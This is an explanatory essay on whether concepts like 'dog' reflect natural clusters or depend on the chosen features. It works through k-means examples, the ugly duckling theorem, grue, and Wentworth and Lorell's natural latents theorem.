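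These replies make the theorem less threatening, but someone still has to supply a rule for how fine the categories should be. The rule in *Clustering Redemption* rules out putting everything in one cluster from the start, so it would divide even the round heap.

### Poodle, dog or mammal?

Every poodle is also a dog and a mammal, and all three words seem to name clusters. Clusters at several levels can fit the same data. Suppose eight animals lie on a single axis, with two poodles at 0 and 1, two terriers at 4 and 5, two Siamese cats at 20 and 21, and two Persian cats at 24 and 25.

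| Clusters | Lowest total squared distance | Reduction from the row above | Groupings that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 34 | 24.5 times | 1 (dogs and cats) |
| 3 | 18 | 1.9 times | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 times | 1 (the four breeds) |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 times | 4 |

With two clusters, the best answer is dogs and cats, and with four it is the breeds. With three, we must split either the dogs or the cats, and both choices are equally good. The data therefore support two levels, species and breed, and give no reason to stop at three clusters.

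Wu and colleagues found something similar in 248 leukaemia samples. Doctors divide these into two types, or into six by splitting one of the two into five. The k-means landscape had a single funnel at two clusters and largely a single funnel at six, but competing funnels at four and five. The standard measures they tried did not clearly point to two or six. This is one data set, and Wu and colleagues say others need testing. Most solutions with two clusters also matched the diagnoses little better than chance, so the landscape may indicate the right number of groups even when k-means does not find the right groups.

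Several levels needn't be a problem for Wentworth, because a person can know the words "poodle", "dog" and "mammal" and use each when it helps. But a child who sees someone point at a poodle and say "dog" can't tell which level the speaker means. Hearing a terrier called "dog" too would rule out "poodle", and hearing that a cat isn't a dog would rule out "mammal".

### Grey three-legged dogs

In a comment on *Natural Latents*, a reader objected that the dogs in any subset share whatever all dogs share, plus something of their own. Grey three-legged dogs, for example, also share their colour and number of legs. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets, and no learner could form a concept for each, so the theory needs a reason to prefer "dog".

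Another reader's comment about trees limits which collections qualify. Two firs share details that an acacia lacks, so knowing that both are trees doesn't account for everything they have in common. The reader concluded that "tree" is a category of kinds of tree, such as fir, acacia and elm, and not directly of individual trees. "Plant" would then be a higher-level category.

"Dog" could be a category over breeds in the same way. Wentworth instead compares large random sets of dogs, each with roughly the same mix of breeds. Neither proposal includes a worked calculation for dogs. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post about Wentworth's theory, says the theory has too few examples and that they are too loosely connected to the mathematics. It proposes testing "dogs in general" separately from a particular dog, Fido.

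The point about trees helps with collections that are too broad, but the collection of grey three-legged dogs is too narrow. Self-consistency excludes it in some cases. Suppose that half of 200 dogs are grey and that ten have three legs, five of them grey. We plot each dog by its number of legs and a colour score of 1 for grey and 0 otherwise. If the five grey three-legged dogs form one cluster and the other 195 dogs form the second, the prototypes are (3, 1) and about (3.97, 0.49). The five three-legged dogs that aren't grey are at (3, 0), which has a squared distance of 1 to the small cluster's prototype and 1.19 to the other, so they join the small cluster. After one round, that cluster contains all ten three-legged dogs, and further rounds don't change it.

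So "three-legged dogs" passes the test that "grey three-legged dogs" fails. Dividing the dogs by colour also passes, with a lower loss (9.5 against 50). If we know that an animal is a dog, we can infer things about its fur, bark and genes, but in this example we can infer nothing about a dog's colour from its having three legs. Wentworth's conditions for a natural latent are meant to capture this difference.

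The cluster account needs self-consistency, because if a group's average picked out a different set of animals, it couldn't be the prototype that defines the group. But three-legged dogs and the two halves of a stretched heap are also self-consistent, so self-consistency doesn't show that a natural category exists.

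## What does the choice of axes decide?

So far, the four corners have had the coordinates A(0,0), B(0,2), C(3,0) and D(3,2). On those axes, the squared distances from the points to their cluster centers add up to 4 for the left and right pairs, {A,B} and {C,D}, and 9 for the lower and upper pairs, {A,C} and {B,D}. Someone else could describe the same four things by different features, give one feature more weight, rotate the axes, or bend them so that equal steps on an old axis become unequal steps on the new one.

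### Dropping and stretching axes

Suppose we drop the first feature. A and C are then both at 0, and B and D are both at 2, so the lower and upper pairs fit perfectly, with every point exactly at its prototype. The left and right pairs each have one point at 0 and one at 2, so both prototypes are at 1. Every point is equally close to both, and the grouping collapses. The diagonal pairs collapse in the same way, and a corner on its own is immediately joined by the other point with the same value. The only grouping that remains is {A,C} and {B,D}. If we drop the second feature instead, only {A,B} and {C,D} remains.

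If we keep both features but double the second, which may be only a change of units, the sum of squares is 16 for the left and right pairs and still 9 for the lower and upper pairs, so the preferred grouping flips. In general, multiplying the second feature by w gives sums of 4w² and 9, so the grouping flips at w = 1.5.

Doubling the axis also raises the number of groupings that reproduce themselves from two to six, out of seven. The rectangle is now 3 by 4, and a single corner can form its own group. If A is alone, the prototype of the other three points is (2, 2.67). Of those three, C comes closest to switching groups, but its squared distance is 8.11 to that prototype and 9 to A, so it stays. By symmetry, the same holds for every corner.

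Statisticians often try to avoid arbitrary units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This turns the rectangle of corners into a square, and the two groupings tie with a score of 4. The scaling also depends on the sample. One elephant among the dogs and cats would greatly increase the standard deviation of weight, so the weight difference between a dog and a cat would count for much less.

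Adding features can change the weights too. If we measure the second feature three times and treat the results as three axes, the left and right pairs have a total spread of 12, and the lower and upper pairs are again the tighter clusters. Muzzle length, jaw length and skull length mostly rise and fall together, so anyone who lists all three gives head size roughly triple weight, perhaps without intending to.

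### Rotating the axes

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the two features with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. For animals, the new axes might be "weight plus muzzle" and "weight minus muzzle", which people wouldn't normally think of as properties. K-means still gives the same groupings with the same squared errors, because it uses only Euclidean distances, which rotation preserves.

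The rotation does change distances under the Manhattan, or city-block, metric. Before the rotation, A is 3 from C and 5 from D. Afterwards, C is at (2.12, 2.12) and D is at (0.71, 3.54), and each is 4.24 from A. If we score a pairing by adding the distances within its pairs, the total for the lower and upper pairs rises from 6 to 8.49, while the total for the diagonal pairs falls from 10 to 8.49. The diagonal pairing goes from clearly the worst choice to a tie for second place with the lower and upper pairs.

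Anyone who uses the city-block metric has to say which axes are the real ones. Euclidean distance doesn't require this, although the relative weights of the axes still matter.

### What each method ignores

Other methods are sensitive to different changes. In a mixture of Gaussians with full covariance, each cloud can be an ellipse of any shape, tilted at any angle. Suppose we replace every point x with Tx, where T is any invertible matrix, so that T can stretch, rotate and skew the space at once. A cloud with centre μ and spread S becomes one with centre Tμ and spread TSTᵀ, and

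(Tx − Tμ)ᵀ (TSTᵀ)⁻¹ (Tx − Tμ) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

The left side measures how far a point lies from a cloud's centre relative to the cloud's spread, and this relative distance hasn't changed. The transformation divides every cloud's density by the same number, which cancels when we calculate degrees of membership. So the memberships stay the same, as long as we transform the starting guess along with the data and the program isn't built to favour certain spreads.

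This freedom from units has a price. With 100 features, each cloud's spread consists of 5,050 separate numbers, and the program needs enough data to estimate them. (The four corners are far too few. A cloud with only two points can shrink onto the line through them, and its density there grows without limit.)

With diagonal covariance, the ellipses must line up with the axes, so each cloud needs only 100 numbers for its spread. Stretching an axis doesn't hurt the fit, because the clouds can stretch with it. Rotation can, because a long cloud that lined up with an axis may now be tilted, and the model can't represent tilted clouds. K-means is unaffected by rotation, but stretching an axis can change its clusters.

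Another approach is to look for peaks, the places where the points are most crowded. If y = h(x) is a new axis, the density of y is the old density divided by the size of the slope h′(x). Stretching the axis evenly divides the density by the same amount everywhere, so the peaks stay on the same animals, but bending it makes the slope vary, which can move them. Suppose the density of animals at weight w is e⁻ʷ, so that the lightest animals are the most crowded. On an axis of log weight, the density is we⁻ʷ, which peaks at w = 1. Logarithmic axes are common, and decibels and earthquake magnitudes both use them. In practice, many programs estimate crowding by counting neighbours within a fixed radius, so the result depends on the units again.

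We can also define a class without using distance, as a group within which the features are independent. Once we know that something is a member, learning one of its features doesn't help us predict the others. If we treat the four corners as one class, with each corner equally common, the first coordinate is 0 or 3 and the second is 0 or 2, independently of the first. The coordinates stay independent if we stretch or bend each axis separately, because that only relabels the values. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are, up to scale, the difference x − y and the sum x + y. The difference is 0, −2, 3 or 1 for A, B, C and D, so it identifies the corner and therefore completely determines the sum.

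| Method | Dropping a feature | Stretching one axis | Rotating | Bending each axis separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Gaussian mixture, full covariance | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
| Gaussian mixture, diagonal covariance | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Peaks of the true density | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
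| Independence within a class | Same for the features left | Same | Can change | Same |

No row is "same" in every column, so a person who picks a method because some changes of axes don't affect its result has still taken a position on the other changes.

### Bending until the clusters disappear

If we can transform the axes however we like, clusters lose their meaning. Suppose 1,000 animals include 495 cats spread evenly between 3 and 5 kg, 495 dogs spread evenly between 20 and 28 kg, and 10 strays spread across the gap. On a weight axis, they form two clear clusters.

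Replacing each animal's weight with its percentile, the share of animals that weigh less, spreads the animals evenly along the axis. A 5 kg animal is at 49.5% and a 20 kg animal is at 50.5%, so the 15 kg gap shrinks to one percentage point. Replacing each percentile with the position that has the same share of a standard bell curve below it then gathers the animals into one smooth cluster, where the gap is about 0.025 standard deviations wide. The cluster is densest at the point corresponding to 12.5 kg, a weight that hardly any of the animals have.

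We've lost no information. Each weight has its own position on the new axis, so we could recover the kilograms exactly.

The same method works with two features. We first turn the weights into a bell curve, as above. Then we find each animal's muzzle-length percentile among animals of the same weight and convert it to a position on a standard bell curve. The new muzzle scores follow the same curve at every weight, so the two scores are independent, and two independent standard bell curves make a round Gaussian heap. A third feature needs percentiles among animals that match on the first two, and so on. Statisticians call this the Rosenblatt transformation. It works for any continuous distribution with no empty gaps in the middle, because different values within a gap would share a percentile.

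The bend is invertible, so we can also turn a round heap into two tight clumps, or nine, wherever we choose. If we first flatten the animals into a round heap and then bend the heap into new clumps, each clump can contain both dogs and cats.

The percentile axis seems contrived because it squeezes the gap, stretches out the cats' 2 kg range, and depends on the whole distribution of weights, while a kilogram is the same for any sample. Limiting how sharply an axis may bend would keep the clusters, but it assumes that we already know which axes are straight. We measured the bending relative to kilograms. If we started with the percentile axis, kilograms would bend just as sharply in the opposite direction.

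### Counting every property equally

Trying to avoid the choice by including every possible property and weighting them all equally leads to the ugly duckling theorem, which Watanabe published in the 1960s and named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. His *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the theorem as an example of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

Suppose there are n distinct things, and treat two predicates as the same if they apply to the same things. A predicate either applies or doesn't apply to each thing, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that applies to two particular things may or may not apply to each of the other n − 2, so any two things have exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates in common.

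With a poodle, a terrier and a Siamese cat, there are eight predicates. The poodle and the terrier share two, "barks" and "barks or doesn't bark". The poodle and the cat also share two, "barks or doesn't bark" and "is curly or doesn't bark", which is false of the straight-haired terrier. That last predicate seems contrived because we built it from "curly" and "barks", but a count of every property must include it.

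In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Blumson gives a version that doesn't need a list of things. He starts from the most specific descriptions, such as the six ways a die can land, and combines them with "or" in every possible way. For the die, this gives 2⁶ = 64 predicates. Any two different results share 16 of these, and each also satisfies 16 that the other doesn't. If resemblance is the number of shared properties divided by the number that either thing has, it is always 16/48, or one third. A raven would then resemble a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie.

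Clustering is useless if we give every predicate its own axis, with 1 for things that satisfy it and 0 for things that don't. By the theorem, any two of n things then differ on 2ⁿ⁻¹ axes, so all of them are equally far apart. If we treat the four corners as four distinct things, there are 16 axes, and every pair is at a squared distance of 8. All seven ways to divide them into two groups are self-consistent, and each gives a total squared distance of 8 from the points to their group means. Whenever all points are at the same squared distance s from one another, a point's squared distance is less than s/2 to its own group's mean and more than s/2 to any other group's mean. Like the landlord's definitions of big and small dogs, the k-means equations are then empty, because every grouping satisfies them.

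Some writers have given up on the idea of overall similarity. Blumson quotes Maclaurin and Sterelny, who argue in their work on biodiversity that if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike. He also quotes Gärdenfors, who sees no way to define similarity by the number of shared properties. Gärdenfors's spatial theory of concepts starts from distances instead, but somebody still has to supply the dimensions.

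Others say the problem arises because there are infinitely many possible predicates and a ratio of infinities is undefined. Blumson replies that the theorem holds even in finite cases like the die.

A more promising response is to deny that every predicate corresponds to a real property, but the right restriction is hard to find. If we keep only the properties that something actually has, any two things still resemble each other to degree one third, because the predicates we removed never applied to either of them. If we keep only the most specific descriptions, no two different things share any, so their resemblance is always zero. Blumson argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory, which accepts "and" properties but rejects "or" and "not" properties, also makes resemblance zero.

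Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. In the three-animal case, if "barks" has a weight of 10 and every other property has a weight of 1, the poodle and the terrier share a total weight of 11, and the poodle and the cat share 2. This makes the poodle more similar to the terrier, but giving the 10 to "is curly or doesn't bark" instead would make it more similar to the cat.

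### Green or grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar count in a 1972 essay on similarity, but he is better known for a puzzle about which properties we may rely on, which uses the invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Suppose t is still in the future. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Past emeralds thus seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the second statement implies that any emerald first seen after t is blue.

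In a feature space, grue is a change of axes. Suppose green is 0 and blue is 1 on the first axis, and seen before t is 0 and unseen before t is 1 on the second. A seen green emerald is then at (0,0). An unseen green one is at (0,1), a squared distance of 1 away, and an unseen blue one is at (1,1), a squared distance of 2 away. If the first axis is instead grue (0) and its opposite, "bleen" (1), the unseen green emerald is bleen and moves to (1,1), while the unseen blue one is grue and moves to (0,1). The unseen blue emerald is now closer to the seen green one than the unseen green emerald is.

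The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't a good reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a time depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find green the odd property, since they would define a thing as green if it is grue and seen before t, or bleen and not seen before t. Kilograms and the percentile axis are in the same position, as each looks odd when defined in terms of the other.

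In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) argues that we expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds are more similar to one another, "however subjective" that similarity is. He thinks people are born with a rough sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of likeness led to good predictions. Science later revises this sense. He also notes that a property can be useful for prediction when its opposite is not. We may learn something about ravens from black ones, but "non-raven" covers things as different as teapots and clouds. Quine therefore has a reason to reject the ugly duckling count, which weights "dog" and "non-dog" equally.

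His answer explains why creatures like us would have useful axes, at least for the things our ancestors dealt with. It doesn't give a rule for choosing axes for data they never encountered, such as gene activity in a tumour.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis wanted the difference to lie in the world. He treated a property as the class of all actual and possible things that have it, so every donkey is a member of the property of being a donkey. "Grue" has such a class too. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). Lewis therefore proposed that a small minority of properties are natural, and that sharing those makes things alike.

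*Naturalness and Projectibility* points out that Lewis never listed solving the grue puzzle among the uses of natural properties, though he is often read as having solved it that way. His proposal also gives little help with dogs. His examples of perfectly natural properties include the mass and charge of particles, and dogs, cats and teapots are all made of the same few kinds of particle. As Blumson notes, everyday things don't usually resemble each other in those respects. We would need a way to get from charge and mass to fur and barking, and philosophers disagree about how that would work.

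Some philosophers question the symmetry between "green" and "grue". One way is to ask what an examined emerald would have been like if nobody had examined it. Presumably it would still have been green, and so not grue. A defender of grue can insist that it would still have been grue, but *Counterfactuals and Grue* argues that this symmetry challenge fails in both of the forms the paper considers. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the puzzle needs a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, and that this requirement defeats the puzzle.

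The need for perfect symmetry also matters for dogs. An emerald has a chemical composition and reflects certain wavelengths, and we would have to redefine those properties too to keep the symmetry perfect. Real features are connected to many others, so changing one axis alone usually leaves evidence against the change. But this evidence only helps someone who has already decided that the other features count.

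### Who chose fur and barking?

The reader who raised the problem of axes under *Natural Latents* objected that people look at genomes, fur and barking only because they already know what dogs are like. They agreed that it is interesting if several choices of axes lead to the same clusters. But the comparison covers only "the axes we already know to be relevant", so choosing which axes to compare already depends on knowing what dogs are like.

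The objection holds against anyone who chooses features because they separate dogs from everything else. Choosing features this way could also make the three-legged dogs, or the poodle and the Siamese cat, look like a natural group. Counting barks so that the Pekinese would be grouped with the dogs was a choice of this kind.

The circularity objection is less convincing about a child. A child can notice fur, which cats and rabbits also have, as well as noise and movement, without having the concept "dog". The child's eyes, ears and brain already favour some features over others, so the axes come from biology, as Quine suggested, and the definition isn't circular. This leaves open whether a creature with different senses would group the same animals together. Nobody could have chosen the genome to make the original concept work, because people used the word "dog" for thousands of years before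 anyone could read a genome.

The reader would have preferred an account that starts from basic facts about the world and ends with dogs. Thermodynamics developed in this order, beginning with the observation that heat can move things and only later arriving at abstractions such as entropy.

### Axes chosen for a purpose

The same comment suggests that the choice of axes may depend on what a concept lets someone do. Pressing on one tooth of a gear turns the whole gear, so it is useful to treat the gear as one thing. The word "stop" covers many different sounds, and it is useful because other people respond to it. On this view, the right axes are the ones that matter to an agent with a goal.

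For the four corners, a purpose would settle which grouping to use. Suppose we'll remember only which group a point belongs to, and will use the group's prototype as our guess for both features. Let the weights a and b be how much a squared error of 1 matters to us on the first and second features. The weights are then no longer arbitrary, because they depend on what we'll use the guesses for. The total weighted error is 4b for the left and right pairs, and 9a for the lower and upper pairs. We should choose the lower and upper pairs if errors on the second feature matter more than 2.25 times as much as errors on the first.

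Purposes also explain why some disputes about categories seem endless. We can compare a dolphin, a cod and a dog on six yes-or-no features. The dolphin shares three with the cod but not the dog (living in the sea, having fins and being streamlined), and three with the dog but not the cod (being warm-blooded, breathing air and suckling its young). If all six count equally, the dolphin is exactly halfway between the other two. A person who builds tanks has good reason to group dolphins with fish, and a vet has good reason to group them with dogs, without either being mistaken about dolphins.

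Which numbers count as similar also depends on what we're using them for. If we're buying bread for guests, 4 is closer to 5 than to 10,000. If we're dividing the guests into pairs, 4 belongs with 10,000 because both leave nobody over, while 5 leaves one guest without a partner. Sorting numbers into odd and even is precise, but it doesn't help us decide how much bread to buy.

Choosing the axes doesn't let people group things however they like. Once the vet has decided that blood, breathing and milk matter, the dolphin's own traits determine its group. Some axes also aren't worth using. If a firm changes a clerk's title to vice-president but leaves the pay, duties and authority unchanged, the clerk has moved along one axis that predicts nothing else, and almost nobody has a reason to sort people by it.

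In practice, researchers often settle their metrics this way, using a goal that comes from outside the clustering. Image recognition researchers compare measures of how similar two pictures are by agreeing on a set of labelled pictures and seeing which measure gets the most labels right. In medicine, *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* argues that a clustering algorithm only constructs clusters, and that someone has to decide whether they are natural kinds. It cites the suggestion that researchers should test proposed subtypes of patients against other evidence, such as whether the subtypes differ in survival.

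*Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology* (2015) argues that two theories of the same subject could each be the best for some reasonable scientific goal and still conflict about what exists. If so, appealing to purpose won't always lead to one set of categories, even among careful scientists.

Using goals to choose the axes introduces another circularity, because people state their goals in terms of concepts they already have. Nobody can want to keep dogs out of the garden without some idea of a dog. A learner could start with crude concepts and goals, such as food and pain, and use each to improve the other. But as with k-means, even if this process settles, different learners may arrive at different concepts and goals.

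The purpose view has the most trouble explaining why people agree so much about which animals are dogs. A vet, a shepherd and a postman want very different things from dogs, so by the reasoning above they should weight the features differently, yet they call nearly the same animals dogs. Wentworth explains this by saying that the dog cluster barely depends on the weights. If so, people's purposes would determine which features they care about but not which animals are dogs.

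## Why might the dog cluster survive a change of axes?

Wentworth argues that the choice of axes hardly matters for dogs because there are many separate ways to tell that an animal is a dog. Its face, fur, bark or genome would each be enough, and often its collar would be too. If so, people who group animals by genome and people who group them by looks and sounds should both find a cluster of dogs. The exact list of features should make little difference as long as people start with a broad and typical range.

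Based on this observation, he proposes searching for clusters that still appear when the features change. He accepts that this robustness sometimes fails, but regards those cases as exceptions.

Only measurements on real dogs can show whether genomes, looks and behaviour point to the same group. Even if they do, the argument has a gap, because several sets of features could each be good enough for recognising dogs and still produce different clusters. For example, a listener who knows how dogs sound can easily recognise one by its bark, but a program that sorts unlabelled recordings might separate large animals from small ones. The search rule helps because it rejects any grouping that only one set of features supports. But this makes every cluster that passes robust by definition, so someone still has to show that the dogs are one of those clusters.

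### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and David Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it captures all and only the information that several things share. (In statistics, a latent variable helps explain observations but is not directly observed.) In one of their examples, Alice draws random purple and green lines. She sends Bob a copy of only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are the natural latent of the two pictures.

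If X₁ and X₂ are two parts of what we observe, a natural latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

Independence: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Recoverability: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Independence means that once we know Λ, we can learn nothing more about one part from the other. Recoverability means we can work out Λ from either part alone. The green lines meet both conditions. Half of the green lines would be recoverable from either picture but would fail independence, because the pictures would still share the other half. All the lines in both pictures would satisfy independence, but we couldn't work them all out from either picture alone.

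In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. We can measure how far recoverability fails by the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after we see one part. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

Some collections have no natural latent. For example, three tosses of a coin of unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one toss can't reveal the bias. With 1,000 tosses, we can treat the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts, and either part gives a good estimate of the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses the same grouping for a die, and points out that two or three such chunks are enough to show that two people's latents match.

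For dogs, the conditions apply to both the memberships and the prototypes in the clustering equations. For membership, the parts are sets of features of one animal. We should be able to tell that the animal is a dog from its genome, or from its face and fur, and many of these features should be independent once we know that it is a dog.

The second is the general properties of dogs, where the parts are large random sets of dogs. The sets must be large because a single dog may be atypical, for example by having three legs. If dogs' weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg, one dog is typically about 10 kg from the average, while the average of 1,000 dogs is typically within about 0.3 kg of it. Two sets of that size therefore give nearly the same average. The sets should also be independent given the general properties, unless they contain many close relatives. People can use the concept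 without knowing all these properties, which include a consensus genome that takes up about 1.2 gigabytes.

### The translation theorem

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about when one person's concept translates into another's. Their paper has the same main title as Wentworth's 2024 post, *Natural Latents*. It makes three assumptions about two people, Alice and Bob:

- They agree on a way to split some of what they observe into two parts.
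- They assign the same probability to every combination of observations in those parts.
- Each of them has a latent variable that makes the two parts independent.

Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Alice can then guarantee that his value always determines hers, if and only if her latent is a natural latent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so anything we calculate from one is independent of anything we calculate from the other. But Alice's latent can be calculated from either part, and the two results always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

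For the other direction, Bob could use the entire first part as his latent. Given that latent, the two parts are independent, because someone who knows the first part learns nothing by seeing it again. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be recoverable from the first part. By the same reasoning, it must be recoverable from the second.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob thinks only in terms of breeds, he can infer from "poodle" that the animal is a dog, but Alice can't infer the breed from "dog". But if both latents are natural, each determines the other.

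The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose the two parts are within ε₁ bits of being independent given Bob's latent, and each part alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In the paper's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether most tosses are heads. A second 1,000 tosses leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that record, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

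A March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents* required only that we could drop any one part without losing information about the latent. Under that condition, two natural latents contain the same information about the observations, but each can also contain unrelated noise, such as an extra coin toss. The September version rules out such noise by requiring that each part alone determine the latent.

The theorem fixes the information in a concept, up to relabelling. A yes-or-no variable such as membership can be relabelled only by swapping the two names, but a variable with many values can be relabelled in many more ways. Kilograms, log kilograms and the percentiles from the earlier example of cats and dogs all contain the same information about an animal's weight, so the theorem treats them alike. But they give different averages: dogs of 5 kg and 20 kg average 12.5 kg on an ordinary axis and 10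 kg on a logarithmic one. So even if Alice and Bob agree about which animals are dogs, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have the same typical dog. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) raises a similar limitation of information theory in general, which describes what information a concept preserves but explains little about how the concept is organised inside.

The theorem also assumes much of what the argument about axes requires. Alice and Bob share the observations and the split, and differ only in the variables they use to explain them. If Alice measures genomes and Bob listens to barks, the match between their concepts depends on recoverability, which we have to check because the theorem doesn't prove it.

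We also can't replace "the same probability" with "nearly the same probability". *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two people's predictions differ only slightly, but their natural latents don't contain approximately the same information. Constructing a latent by randomly redrawing each part given the others still works in the counterexample. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) models learners as simple machines that convert inputs to outputs, and investigates whether they converge when their data and their interfaces with the world differ slightly.

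### How many features are enough?

A small calculation shows how weak features can combine into a reliable one. Suppose half the animals are dogs, and every feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. On each feature, the average dog scores 0.5 higher than the average non-dog. If we add up n features and call an animal a dog when its total is past the midpoint between the two averages, the error rate is

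Φ(−¼ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and ρ is the correlation between any two features within a class.

| Number of features | Error if features are independent (ρ = 0) | Error if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 16 | 16% | 26% |
| 64 | 2.3% | 23% |
| 256 | 0.003% | 22% |
| No limit | 0% | 21% |

With independent features, the gap between the classes grows in proportion to the number of features, n, while the random variation in the total grows only with √n. If one person uses 64 features and another uses 64 different ones, they agree on about 95.6% of animals. This is the best case for Wentworth, because the two people agree this often without sharing any features.

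A correlation of 0.1 is weak, but it removes most of the benefit. At 64 features, the error is ten times higher than before, and more features barely help. All 64 tell us as much as about nine independent ones would, and no number of them can tell us more than ten would. (We've assumed that the correlations push every feature in the same direction. If they pushed some features towards "dog" and others away, part of the error would cancel.)

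If the same correlation also holds between the two people's features, they still agree on about 88% of animals. But they agree on the wrong answer for about 17%, compared with 0.05% when the features are independent. So an influence on both feature sets, such as body size, can make the two people agree even where neither set tracks whether the animal is a dog.

The calculation also assumes that we know the midpoint and which direction is more doglike. A program without labels would have to discover both. The combined score has two separate peaks only if the class averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. With independent features, that distance is 2 at 16 features and 4 at 64. With a correlation of 0.1, it never exceeds 1.6, so a method that looks for crowded regions would find only one region, however many features we measured.

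We can put the same figures into the translation theorem. Before we measure anything, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether an animal is a dog. With independent features, a set of 64 leaves about 0.09 bits on average, so any latent of Bob's that makes two such sets independent leaves at most about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about Alice's "dog". A set of 16 leaves about 0.51 bits, which raises the bound to 1.03, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond the one bit we started with.

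### Why features go together

All of this assumes that many features separate dogs from other animals. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because shared mechanisms keep them together. For dogs, these mechanisms would include interbreeding, inherited genes and the way an embryo develops. On his account, no single property is essential, and the mechanisms explain why we can expect the next dog to resemble the previous ones.

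Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen object that Boyd's account concentrates on similarity, while species also contain stable differences, such as those between males and females or between young and adults. Biologists also usually classify animals by descent, so a descendant of dogs could be a dog even if it had lost most of the usual features. Boyd could count common ancestry among the mechanisms, but his account would then rely less on resemblance. Matthew Slater argues that a stable cluster can support predictions whatever keeps it stable.

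Carl Craver's objection is closer to the problem of axes. He argues that people can divide the world into mechanisms in different ways, and that their interests partly determine which division they use. Someone interested in growth might group a large dog with a wolf, while someone interested in domestication would keep them apart. If Craver is right, Boyd's account replaces a choice of features with a choice of mechanisms.

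Mechanisms also create the within-class correlations that caused so much trouble in the calculation. Growth makes a dog's skull, legs and weight increase together, and breeding gives poodles a set of traits that terriers lack. Even when we already know that an animal is a dog, we can learn something about its ears from its curly coat. Knowing only that it is a dog therefore doesn't make all its features independent. We would also need to know its breed, age and size, for example.

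Recent theory allows for several levels of this kind. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published a theory of concepts called condensation. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) compares the theory's goals and methods to those of Wentworth's work. According to Kirchner's summary in *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the main claim is that there is a right answer about which concepts the data contain, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it.

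Condensation assigns each latent variable to the set of observations it helps explain. A "mammal" variable would help explain every mammal, "dog" only dogs and "poodle" only poodles. For any set of observations, we add up the information in all the variables that help explain it and compare the total with the minimum needed to describe the set. A good model comes close to the minimum for every set at once.

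*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. One model predicts each point from all the points before it. This is perfectly efficient for the whole sequence but very wasteful for the last point alone, because predicting that point requires the other 35. A model with separate variables for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' shape does much better on most sets of points. It isn't perfect, because a single point locates its cluster's centre only approximately.

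Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement between perfect condensations. The more general guarantee is weaker in that it covers "dog" together with all the broader concepts above it, such as "mammal", and doesn't ensure that two people have the same "dog" as a separate piece. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* raises a similar difficulty with oranges, which could be a kind of ball or a kind of fruit. The post concludes that little is known about whether the world strongly favours one way of distributing properties among overlapping concepts or every mind does it differently.

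### What counts as a typical feature?

Wentworth's argument requires a typical variety of features, but animals have many features that have nothing to do with being a dog. Suppose we measure 6,400 independent features, and only 64 of them separate dogs from other animals, each by half a standard deviation. Classifying animals by those 64 alone gives an error rate of 2.3%, but counting all 6,400 equally raises it to 42%. We could discard the irrelevant features, but then we need a way to tell which ones they are.

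Other clusters can also survive a change of axes if we draw the axes from a suitable list of features. If every feature on the list depends strongly on size, we'll keep finding clusters of large and small animals, whichever features we pick. Wentworth could answer that such a list isn't varied enough, and 64 measurements of the skull are clearly less varied than 64 measurements of the whole animal. But a list can be varied in one respect and narrow in another, so we need to know which kind of variety matters.

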